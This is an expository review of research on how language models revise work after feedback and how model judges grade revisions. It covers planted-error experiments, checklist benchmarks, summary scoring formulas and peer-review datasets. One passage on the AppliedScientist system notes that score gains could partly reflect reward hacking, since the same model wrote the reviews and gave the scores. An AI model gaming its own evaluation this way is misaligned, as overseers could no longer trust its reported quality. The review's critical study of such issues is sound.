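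Other research gives this second explanation only partial support. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions and judge other models' answers to them. Judges did better on questions they had answered correctly. Much of this came from a general tendency to call answers correct, which makes judges right more often on easy questions, where most answers are correct. After the researchers adjusted for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly fell below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset. *S2J* (2025) argues instead that how well models solve problems limits how well they can judge answers, but it also reports that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve.

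A panel of different judges may not help much if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded medical answers that another judge had graded wrongly. They gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated.

Another, simpler explanation is that the pairwise judge did not see the comment. A capable judge shouldn't need the comment when the problem is a programming error, but in real conversations the comment may be the only record of what the user needed. The jump from 19% to 48% in the work of Liu and colleagues also supports this explanation. So the 2026 paper's title overstates the evidence when it calls user feedback a signal that language models cannot detect. Nobody has yet repeated the paper's pairwise comparisons with a judge that can see the comment.

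For summaries, the judge also needs the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three judges the same texts with and without their source material. On a collection of factual claims, the source raised accuracy from about 57% to between 78% and 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Every judge with the source did better than any judge without it.

A judge that lacks the information it needs can also give harmful feedback. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised answers that had to meet fixed requirements. Its first answers met 84% of them. Its revisions met 70% after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task, and 87% after a plain request to revise. Even with a perfect list of the failed requirements, its revisions met only 90%, 3 points more than with the plain request.

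### How far the design reaches into subjective work

Planted errors work best where an answer can be plainly wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in answers to 250 creative-writing requests, but people who checked 32 of these answers found that only 59.4% were clearly worse. A story may be just as good after a character's name is changed, for example. The researchers therefore left creative writing out of their main results.

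One can estimate the creative-writing rates from the combined figures in the appendix. The large model made the requested change in about 59% of cases without the comment and more than 99% with it, a gain of about 41 points instead of 9. In the pairwise comparisons, the judge preferred the revisions made without the comment by roughly 53% to 29%. These estimates are plausible because a model can look for a bug without help but has no reason to suspect a harmless change in a story. The comment therefore had more influence on creative writing than on code. However, making the requested change didn't necessarily improve the story, because about two in five of the "errors" were not errors.

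Real feedback raises a different problem, which is whether the judge can tell that a revision has resolved the issue. The researchers compared its verdicts with a person's using *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the judge and the person each passed 60% of revisions, they would agree by chance on 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²). The kappa of 0.81 for planted errors would then mean that they agreed on 91%. The kappa of 0.24 for real feedback would mean that they agreed on 64%, which is not far above chance. For comparison, two of the researchers in the 2025 study reached a kappa of 0.70 when they decided whether a message contained feedback.

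Part of the reason is that a comment such as "that's wrong" leaves unclear what would count as a fix, and the researchers call their measure on real data an approximation. The 0.24 is also imprecise because there were only 63 usable cases, but it still weakens both findings on real conversations. The gains of 19 and 27 points could be too high if the judge passes any revision that visibly responds to the comment. The pairwise judge's mistakes are also uncertain, because the researchers used the issue-resolution verdicts to decide which answer should have won.

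They also removed the most subjective comments in advance, using a model to keep only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question (47.9% of the total). In one example of feedback they wanted to exclude, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This filter makes sense for training a model that serves everyone, but it is less necessary for measuring whether a model uses feedback, since anybody can check whether a recipe is vegan. The real-conversation results therefore leave out many comments about tone, length and personal needs, some of which would have been easy to grade.

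The study also has no human benchmark for the pairwise comparisons, although the researchers tried to create a small one. Their annotators could check whether a revision had made a particular change, but choosing the better of two long answers was too hard because of the fine detail and varied subjects, which had also kept annotators from ruling out regressions. It is therefore unknown whether people would have chosen the repaired answer more often than the judge did.

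### Planting errors in the trial summary

The summary of the heart-failure trial suits this design well. It is short, a doctor can compare it with the trial report, and much of it is factual. One would start from a version that the doctor has approved and that mentions the early stop, then spoil one thing at a time:

| Planted error | Approved summary | Spoiled summary |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial omission | Mentions that the board stopped the trial after 14 of 36 months | Leaves this out |
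| Swapped detail | Adults with heart failure | Adults with high blood pressure |
| Reversed logic | 18% on the drug went into hospital, 24% on the placebo | 24% on the drug, 18% on the placebo |
| Reversed cause | The apparent benefit led the board to stop early | The early stop led to the apparent benefit |
| Wider claim | Adults with heart failure | Adults with heart disease |
| Missing hedge | The drug seems to keep patients out of hospital | The drug keeps patients out of hospital |

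Doctors would need to confirm that each change makes the summary worse. The reversed cause, for instance, is partly true, because stopping a trial early can exaggerate a benefit. The last two rows follow Chen and colleagues and would test whether the model and the judge detect overstatement as well as plain mistakes.

The model would then revise each spoiled summary with access to the trial report. It would receive a full comment, a bare statement that something is wrong, or only a request to improve the summary, with the same number of attempts in each condition. A grader who doesn't know which version was revised using the full comment would check whether the planted error is gone. A judge model used as the grader should receive the relevant passage of the report. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the most relevant 11% of a source was nearly as useful to a judge as the whole source.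 Adding a good reference summary made judges of news summaries less precise, so it would be safer not to give the judge the approved summary as a reference.

The approved summary would still supply the list of facts for finding regressions. Doctors could also compare whole summaries, which is much more practical for a few sentences than for pages of code.

An error of emphasis is harder to plant, because doctors disagree about how much space side effects deserve. But one can still measure whether a model follows a comment about emphasis without deciding whether the comment is right. The model could receive a request for more about side effects on a random half of the summaries and a request for less on the other half. Doctors who don't know which request the model received would then say whether side effects had become more or less prominent in each summary. If they become more prominent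 in the first group and less prominent in the second, the comments caused the difference.

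## Checklists that break quality into yes-or-no questions

An experiment with planted errors tests one known fault at a time. To grade a whole summary, researchers can use a *checklist*, a set of yes-or-no questions about that summary. The answers are less subjective than an overall grade, and each "no" can serve as feedback for the next revision.

Here is a five-item checklist for the trial summary, with answers for the first version and two revisions. Both revisions add that the trial stopped early. Revision A also warns that the benefit may be overstated, but drops the sentence about dizziness to make room. Revision B keeps that sentence but doesn't include the warning.

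| Does the summary... | First version | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|---|
| say that the trial compared the drug with a placebo in adults with heart failure? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| give the share of each group that went into hospital? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| mention that the board stopped the trial after 14 of 36 months? | No | Yes | Yes |
| warn that early stopping may exaggerate the benefit? | No | Yes | No |
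| mention that dizziness was more common with the drug? | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The two revisions get the same score, but A fixed two items and broke one, while B fixed one and broke none. The next round of feedback would be to add the dizziness to A and the warning to B. Some studies report the share of items an answer meets. Others count only answers that meet every item, and by that standard all three versions fail.

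Writing a checklist's yes-or-no questions by hand takes a lot of work, so many newer methods have a model write them, as *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes.

### A thousand problems with ten questions each

Lee and colleagues used checklists for both feedback and grading. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 domains. Almost half are in mathematics or statistics. Another 185 are in the humanities and social sciences, many of them essay questions from South Korean universities, and 142 are in law, mostly from the California bar exam. Each problem has 9.9 checklist items on average.

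A few checklists came from the institutions that set the questions. For most problems, three language models drafted the items from a reference answer and the researchers edited them. GPT-4.1 then graded the reference answers against the checklists, and the researchers removed the 1.1% of items that these answers failed. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items from 100 problems and judged 96.1% of the items appropriate. They rated each item separately, so their review doesn't show that the checklists were complete.

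Each model gave up to five answers per problem, and GPT-4.1 checked every answer against the checklist. In *guided refinement*, the next prompt listed the items the last answer had failed, reworded from "Does the response...?" to "The response should...". In *self-refinement*, the no-feedback control, the model had to find the faults itself and could stop when it found nothing left to improve. A third version, run on two models, showed the whole checklist but not which items the answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of problems on which an answer met every item.

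| Model | First answer | Fifth, self-refinement | Fifth, whole checklist shown | Fifth, guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best self-refinement score of the 34 models, gained less than two points over four revisions. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 completely answered 81.7% of the problems after one revision.

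GPT-5's guided score is oddly low, possibly for a technical reason. Its unsuccessful final answers met only about 10% of their checklist items on average, compared with about 70% for Gemini's, so many of them may have been empty or cut off. The researchers limited outputs to 10,000 tokens, and a model that reasons at length could reach that limit before it answers.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine an answer but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The scores with the whole checklist suggest that models often lack the grader's criteria. Given the criteria, Gemini found most of its own faults and scored 44.5 points higher than with self-refinement. Naming the failed items added another 18.9 points. The criteria therefore accounted for about 70% of the difference between self-refinement and guided refinement. Similarly, a model told only to improve the trial summary can't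 tell from that instruction that this doctor cares about early stopping.

Some answers also got worse with revision. Between the second and third guided answers, Llama 3.1 70B's share of complete answers rose from 43.2% to 59.2%, but the average share of items it met fell from 83.4% to 81.7%, so some answers must have lost items they had met before. The prompt listed only the failed items and didn't remind the model to keep the rest. Unguided revision could do more damage. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third answers, 19.1% of all items went from met to unmet, and only 8.1% went from unmet to met.

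### Why the results on mathematics seem to clash

In *Feedback Friction*, solvers with near-perfect feedback still leveled off below their targets, while some models in this study satisfied almost every request. Subject matter can't explain the difference. The benchmark here has 484 mathematics and statistics problems, and Claude Opus 4.1 must have completed nearly all of them, since it ended with incomplete answers to only about 16 problems overall. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both studies and reached 93.3% in this one.

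A more likely explanation is that the checklist feedback can give away the answer. *Feedback Friction* hid the answer, so the solver still had to work it out. A failed checklist item states what the answer must contain, which is sometimes the solution itself. One biology problem asks which three of eight groups of species fit a description, and one checklist item gives the answer, "1, 4, and 8". On a bar exam question about a broken land contract, the items state how to calculate the damages and which offer to use as the market price.

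The mathematics items reveal less, but they can still remove the hardest step. In one problem, a marble jumps at random along a row of bins until it lands in a portal or a torch, and the solver has to find the chance that it reaches the portal. The key insight is that this chance is the same from every bin on one side of the two traps. One item requires this insight, which leaves the solver with only two equations in two unknowns.

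The grading is also more forgiving, because GPT-4.1 is given the question, the answer and the checklist, but no reference answer. Checking whether a solver has "correctly" found the marble's chance of escape requires the right result, and GPT-4.1's own first answers were complete on only 23.4% of the problems. It could easily pass a solution that follows the right steps but reaches a wrong number. Many of these problems have a known answer, so researchers could compare the final guided answers with it.

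The checklist test is harder than contest mathematics in one way, because an answer has to satisfy about ten items at once. Llama 4 Maverick ended at 59.2% on the checklist test, compared with 73.3% on contest mathematics in *Feedback Friction*. But a strong model can satisfy nearly every item on a checklist and still level off on AIME, where it has to infer what a hint doesn't state.

### When the feedback is also the marking scheme

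Guided refinement uses each checklist item first as feedback to the model and then to score the revised answer. A high score therefore shows that the model followed the feedback, which is worth measuring, but the answer may not be better. If 3.9% of items are inappropriate and they are distributed at random, about a third of ten-item checklists contain at least one. The model must satisfy the inappropriate items too before its answer counts as complete.

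Mistakes by the grader add to the problem. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 90% of items in a small sample. When it wrongly fails an item, the model being tested gets feedback and tries again, but a wrong pass produces no feedback, so the mistakes left after several rounds will tend to be wrong passes. GPT-4.1 judged that Claude Opus 4.1's final answers met 99.5% of their items. If those verdicts were also only 90% accurate, people would find about one item in ten unmet. The true figure could be much lower, since finished answers may be easier to judge.

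Asking for all the verdicts at once, as this benchmark does, may make a judge more lenient. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o check whether answers followed instructions. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.464 when it answered the questions one at a time, but at 0.167 when it answered them together, and its verdicts were then heavily skewed towards "yes". Llama 3.1 70B showed almost the same drop in correlation. GPT-4.1, this benchmark's judge, is newer and may be less prone to this, but it also helped write and filter the checklists and was one of the 34 models tested.

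*Partly guided refinement* reduces the circularity by giving the model feedback on only some of the items and scoring the rest separately. When Lee and colleagues revealed half of each checklist, models accurately incorporated the items they had seen but still struggled with the hidden ones. As with the unnamed wrong cells in the logic grids, a model can't satisfy the hidden items by repeating the prompt. The result suggests that models respond to particular requests without improving the answer much in other ways.

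Failing a hidden item may only mean that the model couldn't have guessed it. A hidden item may also follow from a revealed one. In the trial checklist, the warning about early stopping strongly implies that the trial stopped early. The researchers found little overlap in wording between the items on a checklist, but two items can share few words and still depend on each other. The hidden and revealed items also come from the same checklist and are judged by the same grader, so the design can't detect faults that both miss.

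Choosing at random which items to reveal could make this design more informative. The basic measure of feedback use for each item would then be how much more often models fix it when it is revealed than when it is hidden. Hiding related items together would keep a revealed item from giving away a hidden one.

### Three scores for one summary

The problems in that benchmark don't include ordinary summarising. Yun and colleagues applied the same idea to summaries with FineSurE, an evaluation method that has a model make many small yes-or-no judgments. It checks whether each sentence agrees with the source and matches the summary against a list of *key facts* from the source. This gives three scores:

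- faithfulness = factually correct sentences ÷ all sentences
- completeness = key facts in the summary ÷ all key facts
- conciseness = sentences containing a key fact ÷ all sentences

The feedback from failed checks lists the false sentences, the missing facts and the sentences with no key fact. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote this feedback and revised the summaries. GPT-4o then graded the revisions by the same method.

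| Feedback given | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| On faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| On completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| On conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| On all three, one after another | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 |
| On all three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| On all three at once, trained model | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

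No summaries were revised without feedback, but those revised with feedback on a different fault can partly serve as a baseline. Completeness reached 62.0 when the feedback listed missing facts and at most 45.9 when it was about something else, so the model was clearly using the list. The faithfulness scores are weaker evidence, because feedback about missing facts raised them almost as much as feedback about false sentences did.

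The formula may cause this. If one of four sentences in a summary is false, its faithfulness is 75%. Adding a true sentence about the early stop raises the score to 80%, although the false sentence is still there. The conciseness score has a similar weakness, since a rambling sentence counts as concise if it contains one key fact. If dizziness is missing from the list of key facts, deleting the sentence about it makes the trial summary look more concise.

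However, feedback on conciseness lowered completeness by 2.2 points, presumably because the model cut useful facts along with the padding. When the model got the three kinds of feedback one after another, completeness rose by only 5.1 points, and the final conciseness step may have undone some of the earlier gains. Giving all the feedback at once worked better, but the average across the three scores was 73.2, slightly below the 73.8 from asking only for missing facts.

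To handle such conflicts, Yun and colleagues trained the model on about 7,700 examples in which a larger model reasons about whether each piece of feedback is right and what following it would make worse. They kept only examples in which all three scores rose. The trained model, ReFeed, had the highest average score, 75.3.

The trained model was also less affected by unreliable feedback. When the feedback came from Llama 3.1 8B instead of the more accurate 70B version, the untrained model's completeness was 4.0 points lower and the trained model's was 2.5 points lower. For faithfulness, the differences were 3.2 and 1.9 points. The test relied on the smaller model's natural mistakes, so we can't tell how ReFeed would respond to a deliberately false comment.

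Different models produced the feedback and the grades, but they used the same method, so revisions could score higher on its measures without being better summaries. The researchers therefore tried other graders. ReFeed also had the highest average score under G-Eval, in which a model gives scores from 1 to 5. Three postgraduates assessed the summaries of 15% of the documents, and in their assessments ReFeed raised faithfulness from 77.4 to 87.3, completeness from 42.8 to 54.2 and conciseness from 80.6 to 88.7. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.45 for facts and 0.63 for matching key facts. On two of the three scores, these gains are at least as large as those based on GPT-4o's grades, so they probably didn't result from a lenient model grader. But the postgraduates used the same formulas and a fixed list of key facts, so their assessments couldn't show whether those were the right things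 to measure.

### How the questions set the standard

A checklist can also be stricter than the people it is meant to replace. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* on 160 news summaries and answers to questions, half of which human annotators had judged faithful to their sources. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded them first with a single overall verdict, then with ten general questions about faithfulness, all of which a text had to pass.

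| How the judge decided | Faithful texts passed | Unfaithful texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Ten separate questions | 41.2% | 95.0% |

When a text has to pass every question, small error rates compound. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good texts pass all ten. Some of the questions were also stricter than the annotators. One ruled out any inference that went beyond the source, and failed about half of the faithful answers that drew on several passages. The problem was smaller on a second collection, made up of conversation summaries, where the ten questions passed 76.7% of the good summaries, compared with 91.1% for the overall verdict.

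Model-written checklists can include requirements that nobody asked for. In a third test, on security reports, only 2% to 8% of the correct reports passed such checklists, and the rest often failed because they didn't recommend a remedy. With hand-written checklists, 96% to 98% of the correct reports passed. Changing the judge made little difference, although all the judges were Claude models.

This matters for the low self-refinement scores in *REFINEBENCH*, where models drafted most of the checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers met 72.5% of the items but met every item on only 29.5% of the problems. Part of that gap may come from items that a good answer didn't need. The reference answers and human editing should have limited this, and the experts rejected few items, but they could have accepted items that were reasonable without being essential.

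A few human verdicts can improve a checklist. Asgari and colleagues showed a model 48 texts with the annotators' verdicts and had it rewrite the ten questions. The new list passed 71.4% of the faithful texts in a separate set, up from 42.9%, and caught almost as many unfaithful texts as the old one. When they then asked the model to review its list for gaps and ambiguities without any new verdicts, the pass rate fell to 46.4% after one round. For the trial summary, it would make sense to test the checklist on several summaries that doctors have already accepted or rejected, and to make no further changes after that.

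Splitting a grade into parts doesn't reliably bring model judges closer to people either. In the study by Huynh and colleagues, scoring essays by separate criteria mostly raised GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on one assignment and mostly lowered it on two others. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judge models with six ways of writing checklists, using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This significantly improved pairwise comparisons in 20 of the 48 combinations, but direct scores in none. Many items that tracked human scores poorly still resembled criteria that people had written. The researchers suspect that the human scores were inconsistent, but the items could also be valid and matter little to the overall grade. Counting each "yes" equally ignores differences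 in importance, so in the trial checklist, naming the placebo counts as much as warning that the benefit may be overstated.

### What falls between the questions

A summary could pass all five items and still open with three sentences about dizziness, or mention the early stop in a subordinate clause where few readers would notice it. The checklist can catch some of these problems with easy questions such as "Does the summary open with the main result?" Questions such as "Does it give the side effects the right weight?" and "Does it read well?" are harder to answer, and the last is the old overall grade with only two possible scores.

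Readers disagree most about qualities such as creativity and natural phrasing. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), readers' scores for Korean essays had a reliability of 0.821 for the total, but only 0.405 for creativity and 0.231 for natural phrasing. Two formal criteria, on which scores were close to the maximum, accounted for 44.7% of the language models' lead over students. A total can therefore look reliable, and favour the models, largely because of the criteria that are easiest to satisfy.

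*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that adding up separate scores is wrong in principle for creative writing, because the parts depend on each other. In a story, a character's psychology determines which plot turns make sense, so a change that improves one can spoil the other. The project's own detailed tree of criteria failed for this reason. The argument is weaker for a summary of a trial, where most of the value lies in facts that can be checked one by one. It still applies to a revision that adds each requested fact as a separate sentence and reads like a list. Similarly, training against rubrics produced answers that met more of the criteria but that judges liked less as a whole.

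Whole-summary comparisons can catch some of these problems. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), people compared first summaries with versions that a model had refined through self-evaluation. One in ten pairs had an obvious winner, to catch inattentive raters. To measure feedback use, a checklist study would do better to compare a guided revision with a self-refined one of similar length, using raters who have the source but haven't seen the checklist.

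## Records of real revisions in scientific peer review

Peer review already produces detailed criticism of difficult texts, replies in which authors say what they changed, and new versions that show whether they did. Many of the reviewers' comments are matters of judgement, such as whether a conclusion goes too far. Authors have a strong reason to take the comments seriously, because publication depends on it. By contrast, the feedback in users' conversations with chatbots is often a passing remark. The journal *Nature Communications* has posted reviewers' comments and authors' replies alongside its papers since January 2016, according to *Aspect-Based Sentiment Evolution and its Correlation with Review Rounds* (2026).

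People wrote the revisions in these records, so they don't directly show how well a model uses feedback. But researchers can use the records to test whether a model can grade a revision, or they can give a model the same comments and see what it does with them.

### Checking the reply against the paper

Li, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSUPERVISION*, collected 56,000 *Nature Communications* papers with their review files and built a benchmark from a sample of 557. It contains 8,790 concerns, counting a concern again if it came up in a later round. The model being tested reads the concern, the authors' reply and the revised paper, and then has three tasks:

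- *Characterisation*: say what kind of concern it is and which part of the paper it is about.
- *Verification*: decide whether the authors resolved the concern fully, partially or not at all, say how much the paper changed, and cite the passages that support the verdict.
- *Grounding*: cite the exact passages in the paper that deal with the concern.

| Model | Characterisation | Verification | Grounding |
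|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.691 | 0.501 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.754 | 0.455 | 0.702 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on this task | 0.708 | 0.490 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.563 | 0.376 | 0.451 |

The best verification score of the 15 systems was 0.501, and the best characterisation score was 0.754.

Requiring the grader to cite passages is a good idea, because a grader that only has to answer "resolved" could take the authors' word for it. If the trial summary's author writes "We now mention the early stopping", the grader has to find the sentence in the summary that mentions it. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) has a stricter rule for a model that checks whether reviewers' criticisms are correct. The model can reject a criticism only if it quotes at least eight consecutive words from the paper and a program confirms that the quotation appears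 there. No quotation can prove that something is missing, so to uphold a criticism the model must list at least three terms it searched for.

A genuine passage can still be inadequate. For example, a sentence that reports a new experiment doesn't prove that anyone ran it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) therefore uses a model to test authors' explanations against their code and data. A second model reviews the evidence, and people decide whether to close the issue.

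### Why 0.501 is not an accuracy

A verification score of 0.501 doesn't mean that the model was right about half of the concerns. The score is the average of three F1 scores: one for the resolution label, one for how much the paper changed, and one for the supporting passages. For passages, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × correct passages cited ÷ (passages cited + passages in the answer key)

If the answer key lists four passages and a model cites three, two of them correctly, its F1 is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. For the labels, the researchers calculate F1 for each label separately and average the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. This makes a big difference here, because almost all the concerns have the same label. Here is how a lazy model that always answers "resolved" would do:

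| Label in the answer key | Concerns | F1 of the lazy model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 8,265 | 0.97 |
| Partially resolved | 434 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 91 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.32 |

The lazy model has an accuracy of 94% but an average F1 of only 0.32. A model with a verification score of 0.501 could therefore label most concerns correctly and lose its points on the rare labels and the passages. The gap between 0.754 and 0.501 doesn't measure how much harder judging a revision is than classifying a comment, because the two scores average different things.

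Only 1% of concerns are labelled unresolved, because every paper in the collection was eventually published, usually after its authors had satisfied the reviewers. Trusting the authors' reply is therefore nearly always safe, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a model would notice a false one. The reply clearly helps, as GPT-5.5's verification score was 0.394 with only the paper, 0.236 with only the reply, and 0.455 with both. Researchers could make the test harder by planting errors, as in the experiments on spoiled answers. They could delete the passage that deals with a concern, leave the reply unchanged, and see whether the model still answers "resolved".

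### Where the answer key came from

GPT-5.5 generated the answer key from the whole public correspondence, including later messages in which reviewers either confirmed that the authors had fixed a problem or repeated their complaint. The models being tested don't receive those later messages. This design is sensible because the person who raised a concern is well placed to judge whether the revision settled it. But GPT-5.5 still had to interpret the messages, and it was also one of the models tested, so it may have come first in characterisation partly because the key contains its own classifications.

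To check the key, Li, Jung and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 1,600 of the concerns. The two models gave the same resolution label 84.8% of the time, which the researchers describe as strong agreement. However, Cohen's kappa was only 0.261, because two graders who call nearly everything resolved will agree about 79% of the time by chance. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full benchmark, the lazy model would have matched GPT-5.5 more often than Claude did. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates, and AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was 0.837. But a grader is most useful for catching the few concerns that weren't resolved, and the low kappa suggests that the two models often disagreed about which ones those were.

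They agreed even less about the passages supporting the verdict, with an F1 of 0.441. A model that got every label right but matched the key's passages only this well would have a verification score of 0.81. For the passages in the paper itself, the two models' agreement was 0.710, close to the best grounding score of 0.719. A higher score might therefore show only that a model is better at imitating GPT-5.5. The small Qwen model's results also suggest this. After training on examples from 500 other papers, it beat GPT-5.5 at verification, probably in part because it had learned patterns in the key.

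The benchmark also doesn't include earlier versions of the papers, so a model can't check whether an explanation in the published paper was there before the reviewer asked for it. Yet one of the labels describes how much the paper changed, and without the earlier version, a grader can only infer this from the correspondence.

### What authors say they changed

Several other collections do include an earlier version, so researchers can compare the changes authors said they made with the changes they actually made. In *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) manually matched 196 comments on computer-science papers to edits. The papers' authors addressed 78% of the comments, but only 43% led to edits in the text that the researchers could identify. Another 7% led to other changes, such as a new figure, and the papers' authors dealt with another 28% only in their reply. A reply alone can be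 enough, for example to clear up a misunderstanding.

A missing edit is more worrying when the authors said they would make one. In *Metag*, Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators look for the edits promised in 575 such statements about papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Both annotators found a matching edit for 404 statements, neither did for 59, and only one did for the other 112. The share of statements with no matching edit was therefore between about 10% and 30%, depending on which annotator was right about those 112.

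The task is difficult because so much changes between versions. The final dataset has an average of 928 edits for each statement, and only about seven are relevant. In one case, the relevant edit replaced "in the training procedure" with "(64 vs. 256 epochs)". Even the best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an F1 of only 0.36.

A much larger audit reached a similar figure, but its checker was too inaccurate to support it. Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, used models to extract 84,739 promises from authors' replies at ICLR 2025 and look for them in the final papers. The models found no sign of about 24% of the promises. At EMNLP 2024, a language processing conference, the figure was about 27% of 4,320 promises. Three models were 74% to 78% accurate when compared with human annotators. A checker that is right 75% of the time would report a quarter of all promises as broken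 even if the authors had kept every one.

Some authors break promises, though not always for bad reasons. Missing experiments and comparisons were the most common unmet promises, and Chen and Gurevych point out that a promised experiment may fail or take too long. They propose giving authors a list of their promises before the final deadline and letting them explain why they didn't keep one or report that the checker is wrong.

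Automatic matching is more useful for building large datasets, where some errors are tolerable. *Author-in-the-Loop Response Generation and Evaluation* (Ruan and Gurevych, 2026) used it to link comments, replies and edits in 3,394 papers. People checked a sample and found that 86% of the linked edits from the conference papers and 71% of those from the journal papers were relevant.

| Study | Items | Who matched or checked them | Earlier version included? |
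|---|---|---|---|
| D'Arcy and colleagues | 196 comments | People | Yes |
| Sundar and colleagues | 349 statements of a change, after filtering | People | Yes |
| Ruan and Gurevych | 15,521 sets of comment, reply and edits | Models and text matching | Yes |
| Chen and Gurevych | 89,059 promises | Models | No |
| Li, Jung and colleagues | 8,790 concerns | GPT-5.5 | No |

Earlier versions can be hard to get. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that ICLR doesn't keep the files reviewers first saw, so the study's researchers had to download submissions before revised versions replaced them. Sundar and colleagues used the last preprint authors posted by the submission date, which may differ from the paper the reviewers read.

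### Models revising real papers

Records of human revisions don't include a control in which the author revises without feedback. Researchers can add this control when a model is the author, although one prominent study did not.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, simulated a conference in which models write, review and revise papers. In the current version of the study, which they have updated since October 2025, a model revised human-written papers that all three reviewer models had scored below 6 out of 10. The revisions followed comments written by a model, and all three reviewers scored the new versions higher:

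| Reviewer model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 | 5.29 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.21 | 5.47 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.77 | 6.04 | 0.27 |

Two annotators also checked whether the revisions had addressed the reviewers' complaints, and found that they had addressed 81 of 174 (46.55%). To choose these complaints, the researchers took 22 papers and their revisions, and used GPT-5 to pick out complaints that appeared in the reviews of the original but not in the reviews of the revision. They then removed 56 that rewriting alone could not fix, such as requests for new baselines. More than half of the remaining 174 were still valid, even though the reviewers had stopped making them. The sample left out complaints that the reviewers repeated, and the revisions had probably addressed a smaller share of those, so 46.55% probably overstates the resolution rate for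 all complaints. If the 56 excluded complaints are counted as not addressed, the share falls to 35%.

A reviewer model may raise different complaints when it reviews a paper twice, so a complaint's absence from the next review is poor evidence that the revision fixed the problem.

Together, the two results show that model-written comments led to some real repairs and that the revised papers scored higher, but not that the repairs caused the higher scores. In another part of the study, a model polished human-written papers without changing their content or seeing any comments. When it polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as after the guided revisions. These were different papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better wording could explain much of the gain. Chance could explain some of it too, because papers picked for their low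 scores tend to score higher the next time even if unchanged. Reviewing the original versions again would have shown how much of the gain came from chance.

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested a system that revised 30 ICLR papers over five rounds and could run new experiments as well as edit the text. In one condition, it received the original human reviews in the first round and a model's reviews after that. In the control, every round used the same general instruction to review its own work. Scores rose considerably more with the reviews than in the control.

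The same model wrote the later reviews and gave these scores, so some of the difference could be reward hacking. A separate automatic reviewer also scored later versions higher, but it scored only the papers revised with the series of reviews that began with the human ones, so its scores can't show whether those papers improved more than the control.

The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the execution of the research (85%), such as problems with experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the ideas (11%). This is partly because the system was not allowed to change a paper's central contribution and had to record a concern as unresolved if fixing it would do so. A low resolution rate can therefore reflect what a model was allowed to change as well as how well it used the comments.

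### Comments that deserve a refusal

Reviewers are sometimes wrong, and a good author then declines to make the change. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) has separate categories for authors who reject a request, dispute a criticism or contradict something the reviewer presented as a fact. Models may disagree with reviewers less often than human authors do. When D'Arcy and colleagues had GPT-4 write edits in response to reviewers' comments, it almost never suggested that a comment was mistaken, whereas real authors sometimes did. GPT-4 is an old model, so current ones may behave differently.

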